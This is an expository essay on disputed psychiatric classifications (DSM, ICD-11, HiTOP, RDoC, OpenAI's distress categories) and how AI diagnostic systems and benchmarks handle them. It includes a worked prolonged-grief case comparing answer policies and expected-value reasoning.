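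Bean and colleagues' criteria would not necessarily expose an invalid diagnosis. The researchers treat a widely agreed definition as a strength, citing a benchmark that compares models' output with established psychological categories. A test based on the DSM could do well by this standard because the DSM's definitions are official. *MENTALBENCH*, for instance, could validly measure how well a model applies DSM-5 and still be a poor guide to whether the model's diagnoses help patients.

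A popular benchmark may also make its categories harder to replace. Branford and Kraft (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that developers build systems to do well on prominent tests, so the labels in those tests come to seem like natural facts. One of their examples is a widely used test of toxic language that relies on a single automated scoring tool. The tool's scores have become an accepted standard for toxicity despite its known biases.

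Branford and Kraft support this with examples but do not measure how much benchmarks change what developers build. The incentive is still clear in psychiatry. In the clinic with 2,000 patients, a developer who switched from predicting D to predicting response would produce a more useful model, but that model would fall to the bottom of any ranking based on D.

### When the diagnosis changes the patient

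Unlike Pluto, people can learn how others have classified them and respond. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this a looping effect. Experts describe a kind of person, those people come to see themselves and behave differently, and the experts then have to revise the description.

One of Hacking's main examples was multiple personality, the older name for dissociative identity disorder. Early patients usually had two or three personalities. As the diagnosis became better known, patients began to report many more, sometimes over a dozen. Hacking argued that patients had partly learned from therapists and the media how a person with the condition behaves. Akinlade sees the condition as an adaptive response to severe trauma. The two accounts are at least partly compatible, because trauma could cause the suffering while the diagnosis influences the form it takes.

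There is more evidence that a psychiatric label changes patients than that those changes alter the category in turn. Van Oosterzee cites stigma research finding that a label can increase self-blame, limit access to care and slow recovery. The second half of the loop is much harder to show, since the criteria, treatments and public attitudes all change over the same decades.

AI might strengthen the effect by making a diagnosis seem more certain. Van Oosterzee imagines a patient thinking, "Now that they have seen it in my brain, it must be true." The scan would add nothing if the model had only learned to reproduce psychiatrists' diagnoses, but the patient could not easily know that. The idea that AI strengthens the effect is also conjecture, though researchers could test it by telling some patients that their diagnosis came from a scan and others with the same diagnosis that it came from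 an interview.

Looping would also make it harder to check a model by following patients over time. Suppose a model predicts that a woman's depression will be chronic. She hears this, gives up looking for work and sees less of her friends. A year later she is still depressed, and the researchers count the prediction as correct. They could avoid the problem by hiding the predictions from patients and clinicians until the study ended, if the patients agreed beforehand. They couldn't hide a diagnosis that she had already received.

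## The available classifications and who chooses among them

Every diagnosis in a model's training data or test comes from a classification that somebody chose. A developer can use the DSM or ICD, adopt an alternative built by researchers, or write new categories. The choice affects what a system can output about the man who has had four symptoms of depression since he lost his job:

| Classification | Who maintains it | Main purpose | Likely result for this man |
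|---|---|---|---|
| DSM | American Psychiatric Association | Diagnosis, mainly in the United States | An adjustment disorder, or no diagnosis |
| ICD | World Health Organization | Health statistics and diagnosis worldwide | Much the same |
| HiTOP | A consortium of researchers | Describing which symptoms occur together | A profile of scores, with a raised score for distress |
| RDoC | US National Institute of Mental Health | Research on the brain and behavior | No diagnosis, but measurements of processes such as his response to loss |
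| OpenAI's distress categories | OpenAI | Deciding how ChatGPT should respond | None, unless he mentions suicide or shows signs of psychosis, mania or reliance on the chatbot |

### What the data-driven systems leave to judgement

The US National Institute of Mental Health created the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC) for research rather than clinical use. Scientists use it to study processes such as the response to threat or reward, in people with any diagnosis or none. *Is justice served by reliance on ICD and DSM classifications* quotes the institute's former director, Thomas Insel, who complained that DSM diagnoses rest on "a consensus about clusters of clinical symptoms" rather than any objective laboratory measure. But the psychiatrist Aftab notes in *An Analysis of Objectivity in the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology* that decades of biological research have produced few markers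 that clinicians can use. Even perfect measurements would not show who is ill, because a strong response to threat may help a soldier on patrol and make the same person miserable at home.

The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP), which a consortium of researchers launched in 2015, scores each patient on a set of dimensions. Its developers use a statistical method called factor analysis to find groups of symptoms that rise and fall together across many people. Low mood, loss of pleasure and excessive worry tend to go together, so they form a dimension called Distress. Phobias belong to another, called Fear. People who score high on one often score high on the other, so both belong to a broader "internalizing" spectrum. A general factor covering all psychopathology is at the top of the hierarchy.

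Good evidence supports much of this structure. Aftab cites a combined analysis of 35 studies of DSM diagnoses that produced a similar hierarchy. He also cites a survey of 14,762 people in which DSM symptoms grouped much as they do in HiTOP. Major depression, generalized anxiety disorder and PTSD did not emerge as separate clusters. This fits the very high genetic correlation between anxiety and major depression.

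*The Philosophical Foundations of HiTOP* (Aftab, 2026) summarizes a paper in which members of the group that revises HiTOP deny that it is free of values. Its official description as a "quantitative nosology" (a classification of diseases based on numbers) can make it sound that way. The members give priority to epistemic values, such as fit with the data, but also want a system that helps clinicians and works for marginalized groups.

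Researchers have to decide which symptoms to ask about before they can calculate correlations between them, and the correlations cannot correct a mistake in that choice. HiTOP has no official definition of psychopathology, so in practice it covers whatever clinicians and researchers have studied under that name. If researchers had built a similar system in 1970, they might well have included questions about same-sex attraction, because psychiatrists then considered it a disorder. The answers might have correlated with distress, since gay people faced discrimination, and homosexuality could have been placed in the hierarchy as a result.

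The same answer can also mean different things for different people. Aftab gives the example of a history of legal problems, which can count towards a score for antagonistic behavior. Where the police unfairly target a racial group, legal problems are weaker evidence of its members' character. Correcting for this makes the score fairer and more accurate, so in this case the same change serves a moral aim and a scientific one.

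Clinics still need cut-offs, and HiTOP's developers suggest benchmarks for mild, moderate and severe problems. These use T-scores, which have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. If scores follow a bell curve, a cut-off of 65 picks out about 7% of people and a cut-off of 60 about 16%. According to *The Philosophical Foundations of HiTOP*, impairment seems to rise in a straight line with severity in most areas of psychopathology, with no point where it suddenly gets worse. The choice of cut-off therefore depends on resources, access to care and the risk of overdiagnosis.

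Aftab, who belongs to the HiTOP consortium, calls its core model "weakly normative". Most non-epistemic value judgements come in later, when a clinician decides what to do about a patient's scores. The DSM and ICD mix these judgements into the criteria from the start. HiTOP's separation is useful to a researcher who wants to study symptoms without first settling what a disorder is.

For an AI product, though, moving the judgement could make it harder to find. Anyone can look up the DSM's threshold of five symptoms and criticize the APA for it. If a developer converts HiTOP scores into "mild" and "severe", the cut-off may exist only in the software's settings. The developer could avoid this problem by publishing the cut-off and the reasons for it.

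### Categories that a company writes

Neither manual explains how a chatbot should answer someone who may be manic, so AI companies have a good reason to write some categories of their own. In October 2025 OpenAI described its work on ChatGPT's responses in three areas: psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. It estimated that in a given week:

- about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania
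- about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent
- about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT

OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users that month, so the second and third groups would each have contained about 1.2 million people. The company acknowledged that because such conversations are rare, small changes in how they are measured can change the figures a great deal.

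More than 170 clinicians helped with the work, and those who rated the model's responses agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would agree by chance. If they approved of half the responses, the kappas would be 0.42 to 0.54, which the DSM-5 researchers would have called good. If they approved of 80%, the kappas would be about 0.09 to 0.28. In either case, the clinicians were judging whether responses were appropriate, so their agreement does not show how reliably anyone can identify users in distress.

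Emotional reliance is the most obviously value-laden of the three areas. OpenAI distinguishes healthy use from attachment that harms someone's relationships or well-being, or leads them to neglect their obligations. Drawing this distinction requires a view about how people should spend their time, as the criteria for gaming disorder do. For example, a housebound man who talks to a chatbot every evening may be neglecting his friends, or he may not have any.

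OpenAI did not present these categories as diagnoses, but it can change them without the approval of any psychiatric body or of the users it classifies. It also has a commercial interest in where the line between healthy and unhealthy use is drawn.

### The roadmap for the next DSM

The APA is reconsidering its own categories. In January 2026 it published five papers on the future of the DSM, according to the American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026). They come from the Future DSM Strategic Committee, which the APA's trustees set up in 2024. The psychiatrist Maria Oquendo chairs the committee, which has 17 members according to Psychiatric News' *Four Sessions Will Focus on the DSM in Progress* (2026).

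The committee proposes to rename the DSM the Diagnostic and Scientific Manual. Oquendo and colleagues, in *Initial Strategy for the Future of DSM*, explain that "statistical" dates from a time when one purpose of the manual was to collect hospital and census statistics. They want to keep the initials because the DSM "brand" is well known. They say "scientific" expresses a goal, not a claim that the science is settled.

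Four subcommittees made the main proposals:

| Subcommittee | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Structure and Dimensions | Record a patient's context, biology, diagnoses, and symptoms that cut across diagnoses |
| Functioning and Quality of Life | Make both an essential part of diagnosis |
| Biomarkers and Biological Factors | Set rules for admitting biological tests as the evidence improves |
| Socioeconomic, Cultural and Environmental Determinants | Assess circumstances such as poverty systematically and use them in planning treatment |

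*The Future DSM* (2026), Aftab's commentary in Psychiatric Times, describes one of the committee's examples, a patient with prolonged grief disorder, PTSD and alcohol use disorder. The record would also include a low income, the threat of losing a job, childhood abuse, irritable bowel syndrome, an overactive amygdala on a brain scan, and anxiety.

Clinicians could also give a broad diagnosis, such as psychosis, when they know too little for a specific one. That should make diagnosis more reliable, since Aftab notes that clinicians agree more easily on whether a patient has an anxiety disorder than on which one. Broad diagnoses would also let an AI system give a less specific answer when the evidence is limited.

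The place for biology would be mostly empty at first, because the committee accepts that no biomarker is yet good enough for routine psychiatric diagnosis, with the recent exception of Alzheimer's disease. For example, people in the top tenth of genetic risk for schizophrenia have 2.3 times the usual odds of the diagnosis. If about 1% of other people have schizophrenia, only about 2% of the high-risk group do.

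The proposal on functioning makes a value judgement more prominent. Two equally impaired people may rate their quality of life very differently because they want different things. Recording impairment and quality of life separately would show when a clinician and a patient disagree about how bad the patient's situation is. But the subcommittee found no ideal questionnaire, and even the short ones may take too long for many clinics.

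The next DSM, which has no publication date, would be mainly online and probably updated every year. In the American Psychiatric Association's podcast *The Future of the DSM*, the committee's vice chair, Nitin Gogtay, says a separate committee still considers changes to DSM-5-TR. With yearly updates, the APA could correct a bad criterion sooner, but developers would have to record which version each training label and answer key follows.

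### What critics want from the revision

The proposals have had a mixed reception. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The roadmap for the new DSM, the 'bible' of psychiatry, unveiled* (2026), Eduard Vieta, who served on a DSM-5 committee, says he expects the changes to improve validity and reliability. Natalia Martín-María, a psychologist, welcomes the attention to context but warns that too much emphasis on biomarkers could medicalize distress in a new way.

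In *Future DSM Repeats Past Mistakes* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), Ghaemi and Ruffalo complain that the committee has avoided the question of whether the diagnoses are real. They recount that researchers in the 1970s identified 14 valid diagnoses and that DSM-III expanded the list to 292, and they conclude that the other 278 were invalid. "Unvalidated" would be fairer, because a diagnosis that nobody has tested may still turn out to be useful. Ruffalo suggests ranking diagnoses by the strength of their evidence. This would also help AI developers, since the DSM now presents well-supported and poorly supported diagnoses in the same format.

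Oquendo and colleagues acknowledge the problem of validity but conclude that nobody has a solution ready. Clinicians still need some way to describe their patients. That is a reasonable defence of having a manual, but it does not justify keeping every category in it.

In a Psychiatric Times commentary, Aftab asks the APA to explain its thresholds. Spitzer reportedly said of the five-symptom threshold for depression that "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much." Prolonged grief disorder requires symptoms to last 12 months, a minimum that the APA reportedly set higher than the research supported because it feared a public backlash. Publishing such reasons would let critics argue about the actual trade-off, though it would not make the thresholds correct.

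Veldmeijer, Batstra and Van Os (2026) raise a different worry in *The DSM needs more than revision*. They argue that more detail won't help individual patients because findings about groups are too weak to explain an individual case. They would base treatment on a conversation about the patient's experience and circumstances, and keep a few broad categories for insurance, statistics and planning. They keep the categories because conversation alone could make care vary more between clinicians and be harder to standardize. Even with these categories, an AI system would have much less to check its answers against.

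### Money and professional interest

Many of the experts who write the DSM have financial ties to drug companies. Davis, Diianni and colleagues, in *Undisclosed financial conflicts of interest in DSM-5-TR*, searched a US database of industry payments to doctors. Prescrire's *DSM* (2024) summarizes the results for the 92 American doctors on the DSM-5-TR panels and task force:

| Group | Members with industry ties | Share |
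|---|---|---|
| Panels | 53 of 86 | 62% |
| Task force, which made the decisions | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| Total | 55 of 92 | 60% |

The financial ties date from the three years before work on the revision began. *Revising the DSM-VI* (Jackman, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) puts the payments at more than $14.2 million. It describes the 60% as a share of the task force, but 60% is the figure for both groups combined. The proportion with ties had barely changed since DSM-5, except on the task force, where it fell from two thirds to one third.

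These figures show that many members had a reason to favor the industry, but not that any of them did. If the APA published the votes, researchers could look for bias by comparing how members with and without payments voted on the same proposals.

Allen Frances thinks specialists' intense interest in a diagnosis is a bigger problem than money. MDedge's *DSM-5-TR Panel Members Received $14M in Undisclosed Industry Funding* quotes him as arguing that such specialists will always want to expand the diagnosis. If he is right, banning payments would not be enough, and committees would also need members with no stake in the diagnosis under review.

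*Postpartum Psychosis and Diagnostic Sclerosis* (Aftab, 2026) reports, however, that the APA has added only one new category since 2013, prolonged grief disorder, and that it has the cautious 12-month limit. Fear of criticism can evidently counter the interests that favor new diagnoses.

The APA also earns money from the manual. Ghaemi and Ruffalo call DSM sales the APA's main source of income and suspect that this income drives the revisions. Their article discloses that Ghaemi works for the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb.

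### Who can change what

A category passes through several hands before an AI system applies it to a patient:

| Who decides | What they can change | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|
| The APA or WHO, as author | Categories, criteria and thresholds | The APA's trustees and members, or the WHO's member states |
| Governments and insurers | Which codes to accept and what to pay for | Voters, regulators and courts |
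| The APA or WHO, as licence holder | Who may copy the text, and on what terms | The same bodies as above |
| AI developer | Which classification to use and how to turn it into software | Customers, regulators and courts |
| Clinic | Whether to use the system and what patients see | Patients, regulators and courts |
| Benchmark author | Which answers count as correct | Mainly other researchers |

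Anyone can propose a change to the DSM, but the proposal must include evidence about validity, reliability, usefulness and possible harm. According to Gagné‐Julien and Friesen (2026), in *Why Should People with Lived Experience Be Included in the DSM Revision*, a review committee then recommends the change, the steering committee approves it, and the public comments. The steering committee makes any further changes, and the final version goes to the APA's assembly and trustees.

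Postpartum psychosis shows how difficult it can be to change the DSM. The risk of a first episode of psychosis or mania is about ten times higher soon after childbirth, and such episodes can lead to suicide or infanticide. The DSM has no separate diagnosis for them. Specialists have proposed one, citing evidence on symptoms, course, genetics and response to lithium. Aftab argues that the APA demands so much evidence, and that insiders can veto proposals so easily, that changes rarely succeed. A high standard protects people from badly supported diagnoses, but many diagnoses already in the manual never had to meet it.

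Governments can modify or delay a classification, as the United States has done with the ICD. South Korea keeps a national classification based on the ICD, so the World Health Assembly's approval in 2019 of ICD-11, which includes gaming disorder, did not by itself make the disorder a diagnosis there. After the approval, the Korean health ministry favored recognizing gaming disorder, while the culture ministry, which promotes the games industry, opposed it. The government set up a joint council to consider the question.

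A change to the DSM can have far larger effects than the APA intended when insurers act on it. When researchers found the genetic cause of Rett syndrome, a severe developmental disorder, the APA removed the syndrome from the DSM. Oquendo and colleagues report that some American insurers then stopped covering treatment for its psychiatric symptoms, although patients still had those symptoms and needed the treatment.

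It is unclear how much insurers need the DSM. Aftab, like Ghaemi and Ruffalo, points out that doctors could bill with ICD codes alone. But according to Oquendo and colleagues, American insurers use the DSM's criteria as well as the ICD codes when they reimburse care. The DSM thus seems to influence payment partly because of custom, which insurers could change without waiting for the APA.

Licences affect which manual a developer chooses. The APA holds the copyright in the DSM, so a company that wants to copy the criteria into a product may need to pay for permission. The WHO lets people copy ICD-11 for free but forbids them to distribute altered versions. A developer who disagreed with ICD-11's rule on bereavement could ignore it but not publish a version of ICD-11 that changed it.

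Developers still have a good deal of freedom. Cremaschi and colleagues removed ICD-11's codes for relationship problems and maltreatment from their database without needing the WHO's approval. A benchmark author can have just as much influence by giving credit for only one diagnosis.

The clinic has the most direct duty to the patient but almost no say over the categories. If a widow objects to a diagnosis of depression three weeks after her husband's death, her psychiatrist can reconsider the diagnosis but cannot change the rule behind it, and can blame the APA for that rule. The APA can reply that it warned clinicians not to apply its criteria mechanically, and the developer can reply that its software follows the manual correctly. All three may be right, but the widow still has nobody to appeal to.

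### Expertise

Psychiatrists are obvious candidates to write the classification because they know the research and see the patients. The philosopher Sam Fellowes, whom Gagné‐Julien and Friesen discuss, adds that a good classification requires knowledge of other areas of science and of how symptoms cluster across many people, which a person doesn't gain by having a disorder.

Someone who knows how often a threshold produces false diagnoses must still decide how many to accept. In 2017 the philosopher Tamara Browne therefore proposed that an independent panel of philosophers, sociologists and bioethicists help revise the DSM. The panel would identify the value judgements in proposed diagnoses and consider their social effects.

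Blease (2017), in *Philosophy's Territorialism*, agrees that the DSM needs outside reviewers but objects to Browne's choice of reviewers. Philosophers and sociologists have values and biases too, and Blease asks, "Who shall probe their values?" They can also get the facts wrong. Many assumed that teaching the public about depression would reduce stigma, but Blease found no evidence that it had. Blease would add social and evolutionary psychologists, cognitive scientists and anthropologists to the panel.

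Browne considers it a value judgement to treat the context of someone's depression as irrelevant to whether they are ill. Blease replies that science can inform this judgement. According to one evolutionary theory, depression helped our ancestors concentrate on difficult social problems. If that were true, it might matter whether a patient's depression was a response to such a problem.

Blease is right that evidence can change a value judgement, and a panel that predicts social effects should include people who know how to measure them. Still, even if the evolutionary theory were correct, someone would have to decide when the benefits of a depression were worth the suffering. Doctors make a similar decision about fever, which they sometimes treat even though it helps the body fight infection.

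### Participation by the people classified

Both panels consist of academics. Others argue that people with a diagnosis should help to write it, an idea that Spitzer once dismissed as "politically correct nonsense". Gagné‐Julien and Friesen group the arguments for it into three types:

- **Ethical and political.** People should have a say in rules that greatly affect their lives.
- **Epistemic.** People who have lived with a condition may notice mistakes and assumptions that clinicians miss.
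- **Epistemic injustice.** Ignoring what patients know because of prejudice against them wrongs them and also makes the classification worse.

For example, some people hear voices that distress them and others hear voices that help them. People who hear voices are well placed to explain the difference, which is relevant to cases like that of Simon, the lawyer who found messages in candle wax. Patients would add to scientists' knowledge without replacing it, which answers part of Fellowes's objection.

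The APA received about 13,000 comments from the public on proposed criteria for DSM-5, but did not publish them or, in most cases, explain how it used them. The DSM-5 task force had one patient representative, a former president of the National Alliance on Mental Illness, a group that critics accuse of conflicts of interest. For DSM-5-TR, one patient representative sits on the steering committee and none on the review committees.

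Tami Benton, a member of the new committee, said in WBHM's *It's the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis* that earlier revisions did not include enough voices. The committee's leaders held feedback sessions at the APA's annual meeting in May 2026 and plan focus groups with patients and carers. But Veldmeijer and colleagues call the planned participation "consultative rather than constitutive", because the committee has not explained how patients will shape the manual itself.

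Consultation can leave people feeling used. Gagné-Julien and Friesen quote patients who worked on research projects and never learned what became of their contributions. Gagné-Julien and Friesen recommend a committee consisting only of people with lived experience, and at least two such people on every review committee. They also want the APA to decide in advance whether the new committee could veto or delay a change.

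Choosing the representatives would be hard. Jackman and colleagues, who lead lived-experience work in several countries, argue that institutions tend to leave out the people who most strongly reject psychiatric diagnosis. Other patients want more diagnoses, or want to keep the ones they have, as many people with Asperger's syndrome did. Two seats cannot represent all these views. Diagnoses also affect people who don't have one. Critics of gaming disorder, for example, worried about its effect on healthy gamers.

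### Fitness for a purpose

A classification can also gain authority by being useful for a particular task. Aftab regards the categories that clinicians make from HiTOP scores as practical tools, which people should adopt if they help with prediction and treatment. If a clinic wants to know who will respond to a treatment, a developer can compare predictions from DSM diagnoses with those from HiTOP scores and use whichever works better, without relying on any committee's reputation.

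The test works only after someone has chosen the purpose. An insurer may want to limit spending, a clinician to choose a treatment, and a patient to get time off work. A category that serves one of these purposes well may serve the others badly, and the fact that a category predicts cost most accurately does not make it the right definition of an illness.

Each of the three grounds is therefore better suited to some decisions than to settling all of them alone. Experts can estimate the effects of a threshold, and a trial can show whether a category helps with a given task. The people affected have the strongest claim to a say in which tasks matter and which errors are worse. This division is not exact, because patients also know facts and scientists also have values, but it gives each group a reason to take part.

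### Procedural standing

Mushkani uses "procedural standing" to mean the ability of affected people to influence, contest, revise or appeal decisions about an AI system, including decisions about its categories, and not just to supply it with data. A lack of procedural standing is one of the conditions for ontological flattening. On this definition, the people who commented on DSM-5 had at most a little standing, since the APA could ignore their comments without giving a reason. A ChatGPT user whose messages OpenAI counts as a sign of emotional reliance has almost none.

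A clinic could give its patients more say in how it uses the DSM than they have in how the manual is written. It cannot change the DSM's bereavement rule, but it can decide how its own software uses the rule. For instance, it could ask a panel of patients, including some who have been widowed, whether the program should suggest a diagnosis of depression in the first months after a death. The panel would need to know how many cases of serious depression the clinic might miss if the program did not suggest it, and would need the power to have the setting changed.

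## How an AI system should reason when its categories are disputed

An AI system often has to answer before anyone has settled which category is right. Elena, an invented patient, is 52, and her sister died eight months ago. Nearly every day since then she has longed for her sister, found the death hard to believe, and felt numb and lonely. She sleeps badly, has stopped seeing friends and has cut her hours at work. Her doctor asks an AI system whether she has prolonged grief disorder, a diagnosis new in both ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR.

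Elena does not have the disorder according to DSM-5-TR. She meets the six-month requirement in ICD-11, but that is only half of the ICD-11 rule, so it does not establish that she has the disorder according to that manual. People often leave out the other half when they summarize the difference between the manuals as six months against twelve.

### What the two manuals require

According to the American Psychiatric Association's *Prolonged Grief Disorder* page, the loss must have happened at least a year ago for an adult to meet the criteria for the diagnosis, and at least six months ago for a child or adolescent. Elena cannot meet this requirement yet, however bad her grief is.

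The WHO's text, reproduced in Find-A-Code's *6B42 Prolonged grief disorder*, requires the grief to have lasted "more than 6 months at a minimum" and to clearly exceed what is normal in the person's society, culture or religion. Someone who has grieved for more than six months, but no longer than her culture considers normal, therefore doesn't get the diagnosis. Elena's eight months meet the minimum, but her doctor still has to judge whether her grief clearly exceeds those norms.

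Eisma (2023), in *Prolonged grief disorder in ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR*, sets out the criteria side by side. For adults, they come down to this:

| | ICD-11 | DSM-5-TR |
|---|---|---|
| Time | More than six months at a minimum | Death at least 12 months ago |
| Core symptom | Longing for the dead person or preoccupation with them | The same, nearly every day for the last month |
| Other symptoms | Intense emotional pain, with no minimum number of symptoms | At least three of eight, nearly every day for the last month |
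| Effect on life | Significant impairment, or functioning only with great effort | Clinically significant distress or impairment |
| Norms | Grief clearly exceeds them | Grief clearly exceeds them |

ICD-11's time rule is also ambiguous. Treml, Linde and colleagues (2024), in *Prolonged grief disorder in ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR*, point out that it seems to mean six months of intense grief, not just six months since the death. Suppose Elena spent the first three months looking after her sister's children and her intense grief began only afterward. She would have had five months of symptoms, and a program that counted from the date of death would wrongly treat the time requirement as met.

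Treml and colleagues applied the ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR criteria to 1,062 bereaved people from a representative German sample. Fifty-seven (5.4%) met ICD-11's criteria and 50 (4.7%) met DSM-5-TR's. Forty-one met both, 16 met only ICD-11's and nine met only DSM-5-TR's, so ICD-11 is not always the more lenient manual. But when the researchers counted six months from the death instead, everyone who met DSM-5-TR's criteria also met ICD-11's, and another 22 people met only ICD-11's.

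### Where the cut-offs came from

Eisma argues that any cut-off for the length or severity of grief will be arbitrary, because both vary continuously. The claim that the APA chose twelve months for fear of a backlash comes from Holly Prigerson, who helped to agree on the DSM criteria. She recalled that her research team and another both felt able to identify the disorder at six months. But the APA "begged and pleaded" for a year, which Prigerson thought was politically smart (The Japan Times, 2022). *A History of Prolonged Grief Disorder's Inclusion in the DSM* notes that a published history of the decision doesn't mention this fear. That history records only that the expert panel recommended keeping the durations already in DSM-5.

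There was also a scientific case. Psychiatric News' *Diagnosis of Prolonged Grief Disorder Proposed for Inclusion in DSM-5* (2020) cited data showing that symptoms lasting more than a year differ clearly from normal grief and are associated with a worse prognosis. This supports having a diagnosis, but it doesn't show that twelve months is a better cut-off than six, because symptoms might also differ from normal grief at eight months. *Prolonged grief disorder* (2025), a review in The Lancet, puts the typical onset between six and twelve months after the death, the period Elena is in now.

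In *Are 'time' and 'culture' useful and necessary diagnostic requirements*, Redican, Shevlin and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 3,000 bereaved adults in the United Kingdom, Ireland and Ontario. They found no sharp fall in symptoms around six months after the loss. This is weak evidence, since only 4–6% of each sample had lost someone within the last six months and nobody was followed over time. They also cite a study that followed older adults who had lost a spouse. In it, 20.9% screened positive for the disorder after two months, 18.9% after six and 13.4% after eleven.

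If the same people answered each time, at least 29% of those who screened positive at six months no longer did at eleven. A twelve-month rule would spare them a diagnosis but make those who still screened positive wait for one, and Elena could be in either group.

The rule about norms is no easier to apply. Among people in the survey who met the symptom and impairment requirements, 21–26% could not say whether their grief exceeded the norms of their community. When Redican and colleagues asked how long an average person takes to come to terms with the death of a sibling, 3–6% answered less than six months, and 28–37% answered more than ten years. The researchers acknowledge that coming to terms with a death is different from grieving too badly to work, but a doctor who looked to public opinion for the norm would still struggle to say that Elena had exceeded it.

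### Six ways to answer

An AI system could follow at least six policies:

| Policy | What it would tell Elena's doctor |
|---|---|
| Defer to one manual | "No" if the developer chose DSM-5-TR, "possibly" if the developer chose ICD-11 |
| Name the manual and edition | She does not meet the DSM-5-TR criteria, because her sister died less than 12 months ago |
| Report several manuals | The same, but ICD-11 allows the diagnosis if her grief clearly exceeds the norms of her culture |
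| Describe her without a label | She has had severe grief for eight months, sleeps badly, and has withdrawn from friends and work |
| Choose the action that is best under every classification | Ask about suicidal thoughts, check for depression, treat the insomnia and see her again soon |
| Abstain and refer | A grief specialist should assess her |

Deferring to one manual makes answers consistent and easy to check, and a clinic needs this if its insurers accept only one manual. But it also applies that manual's compromises to every patient without telling them. Elena's doctor might take a plain "no" to mean that her grief is healthy, when it means only that the APA chose a time threshold she won't reach for another four months.

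Naming the manual and edition fixes that misunderstanding, but the answer "not under DSM-5-TR", though true, doesn't much help the doctor decide whether to offer treatment.

Reporting several manuals risks false balance, because answers presented side by side look equally well supported. A system that reported every classification would include discredited ones alongside sound ones. Reporting can also make the manuals seem further apart, or closer together, than they are for a particular patient. In the German sample, 1,037 of the 1,062 people (98%) got the same result from both manuals, mainly because they met neither set of criteria. Among the 66 who met at least one set, 25 (38%) met only one. The 38% figure is more relevant to Elena. A system could reduce the risk of false balance by reporting only classifications in current use and giving the evidence behind each.

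Describing Elena without a label keeps details that a code would lose, but it doesn't work when a form has space only for a diagnosis and the insurer won't pay without one. Eisma notes that in many countries people need a medical label to have mental health care reimbursed. In one meta-analysis, an estimated 49% of people bereaved by an unnatural death had pathological grief. Eisma finds it reasonable not to call such a common response a disorder, but hard to defend withholding effective care on that basis. A label can also direct someone to the right treatment. In a randomized trial that Eisma cites, therapy designed for grief reduced prolonged grief symptoms more than therapy designed for depression did.

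A doctor who needs a code might be tempted to record depression instead. Redican and colleagues observe that a person suffering soon after a death can receive virtually any psychiatric diagnosis except the one for grief. If Elena's doctor recorded depression, she would get some care, but possibly the less effective kind. A developer who later trained a model on her record would also be using a wrong label.

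An AI system can avoid the argument about labels by choosing an action that is best under every classification. Whichever manual is right about grief, Elena's doctor should find out whether she is suicidal. Both manuals also allow a diagnosis of depression eight months after a death, so checking for it makes sense under either. The American Psychiatric Association says that cognitive behavioral therapy for insomnia improves sleep and that support groups can reduce isolation.

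Often, though, no action is best under every classification, or only modest ones are. Intensive grief therapy might be the best choice if Elena has a disorder but waste scarce appointments if she doesn't. It might even harm her, since Redican and colleagues mention evidence that some interventions are ineffective or harmful when given too soon after a loss. The result also depends on which classifications the developer includes. Including one that treats all grief as healthy could rule out any therapy for grief.

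Abstaining and referring Elena to a specialist is sensible if the specialist can find out something the system can't, but delay can be dangerous. Psychiatric News' *Prolonged Grief Disorder* lists suicide, isolation and poor physical health among the risks of failing to recognize the disorder. If Elena had told the system that she wanted to die, a referral with a four-month waiting list would be a terrible answer. Even without an emergency, abstaining is not neutral. By the time a specialist saw her, a year would have passed since the death, so the system would in effect have applied the DSM's rule.

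### Weighting the classifications by credence

A system could try to avoid choosing a policy by calculating. It would assign each classification a credence, meaning a degree of confidence that the classification is right, and recommend the action with the highest expected value:

Expected value(*a*) = *p*<sub>1</sub> × *V*(*a*, *C*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub> × *V*(*a*, *C*<sub>2</sub>) + …

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> is the credence in classification *C*<sub>1</sub>, *V*(*a*, *C*<sub>1</sub>) is the value of action *a* if *C*<sub>1</sub> is right, and the credences add up to 1.

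Suppose Elena could start grief therapy now or wait four months. Starting now is 10 points better than waiting if a classification that counts her as ill is right, but 4 points worse, through wasted time and needless worry, if one that counts her as healthy is right. The system should recommend starting now if its credence in the first classification is above 4 / (4 + 10), or about 29%. This is the same cut-off formula as for a single patient, with 4 and 10 as the two losses.

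The calculation works because both numbers measure the same thing, Elena's health and time. It fails if the classifications disagree about what counts as a benefit. Defenders of the second classification might believe that longing for a dead sister is a fitting expression of love. On their view, therapy that makes Elena long for her sister less takes something valuable from her. They might also score therapy at −4, but their score would be in different units from the first classification's.

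Nobody has said how many of the clinic's points one of their points is worth. If it is worth one, the cut-off stays at 29%. If it is worth three, the downside of therapy counts as 12 of the clinic's points, and the cut-off rises to 12 / (12 + 10), or about 55%. A system with a credence of 40% would recommend therapy in the first case and waiting in the second. Neither classification includes this exchange rate, and more data about grief wouldn't provide it. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty call this the problem of intertheoretic value comparisons.

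A developer could rescale the two views so that each has the same amount at stake. Therapy would then score +1 on one view and −1 on the other, and the system would always follow the view with the higher credence. But this is also a value judgement, because it gives a mild preference on one side as much weight as a grave concern on the other.

It is also unclear what the credence refers to. If the cut-off is partly a convention, asking for the probability that six months is correct is like asking for the probability that adulthood really begins at 18. Credences are more useful for predictions than for judging manuals. For example, the system can sensibly estimate the probability that Elena will still be unable to work normally in four months, or that therapy would change that.

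### Finding out what the disagreement is about

Ward, Sullivan and Durrant (2024), in *Epistemic disagreement in psychopathology research and practice*, offer a procedure for handling conflicting claims about facts. It has seven steps:

1. Check that the disagreement is real, and whether it concerns facts or ethics.
2. Identify the task, such as classification, prediction or explanation.
3. Identify the people involved and their perspectives.
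4. State the claim and its denial precisely, and look for reasons to doubt one's own side.
5. Ask whether the people who disagree are epistemic peers, meaning people with comparable evidence and ability.
6. Keep the claim, change it, or suspend judgement and look for more evidence.
7. Come back later and reconsider.

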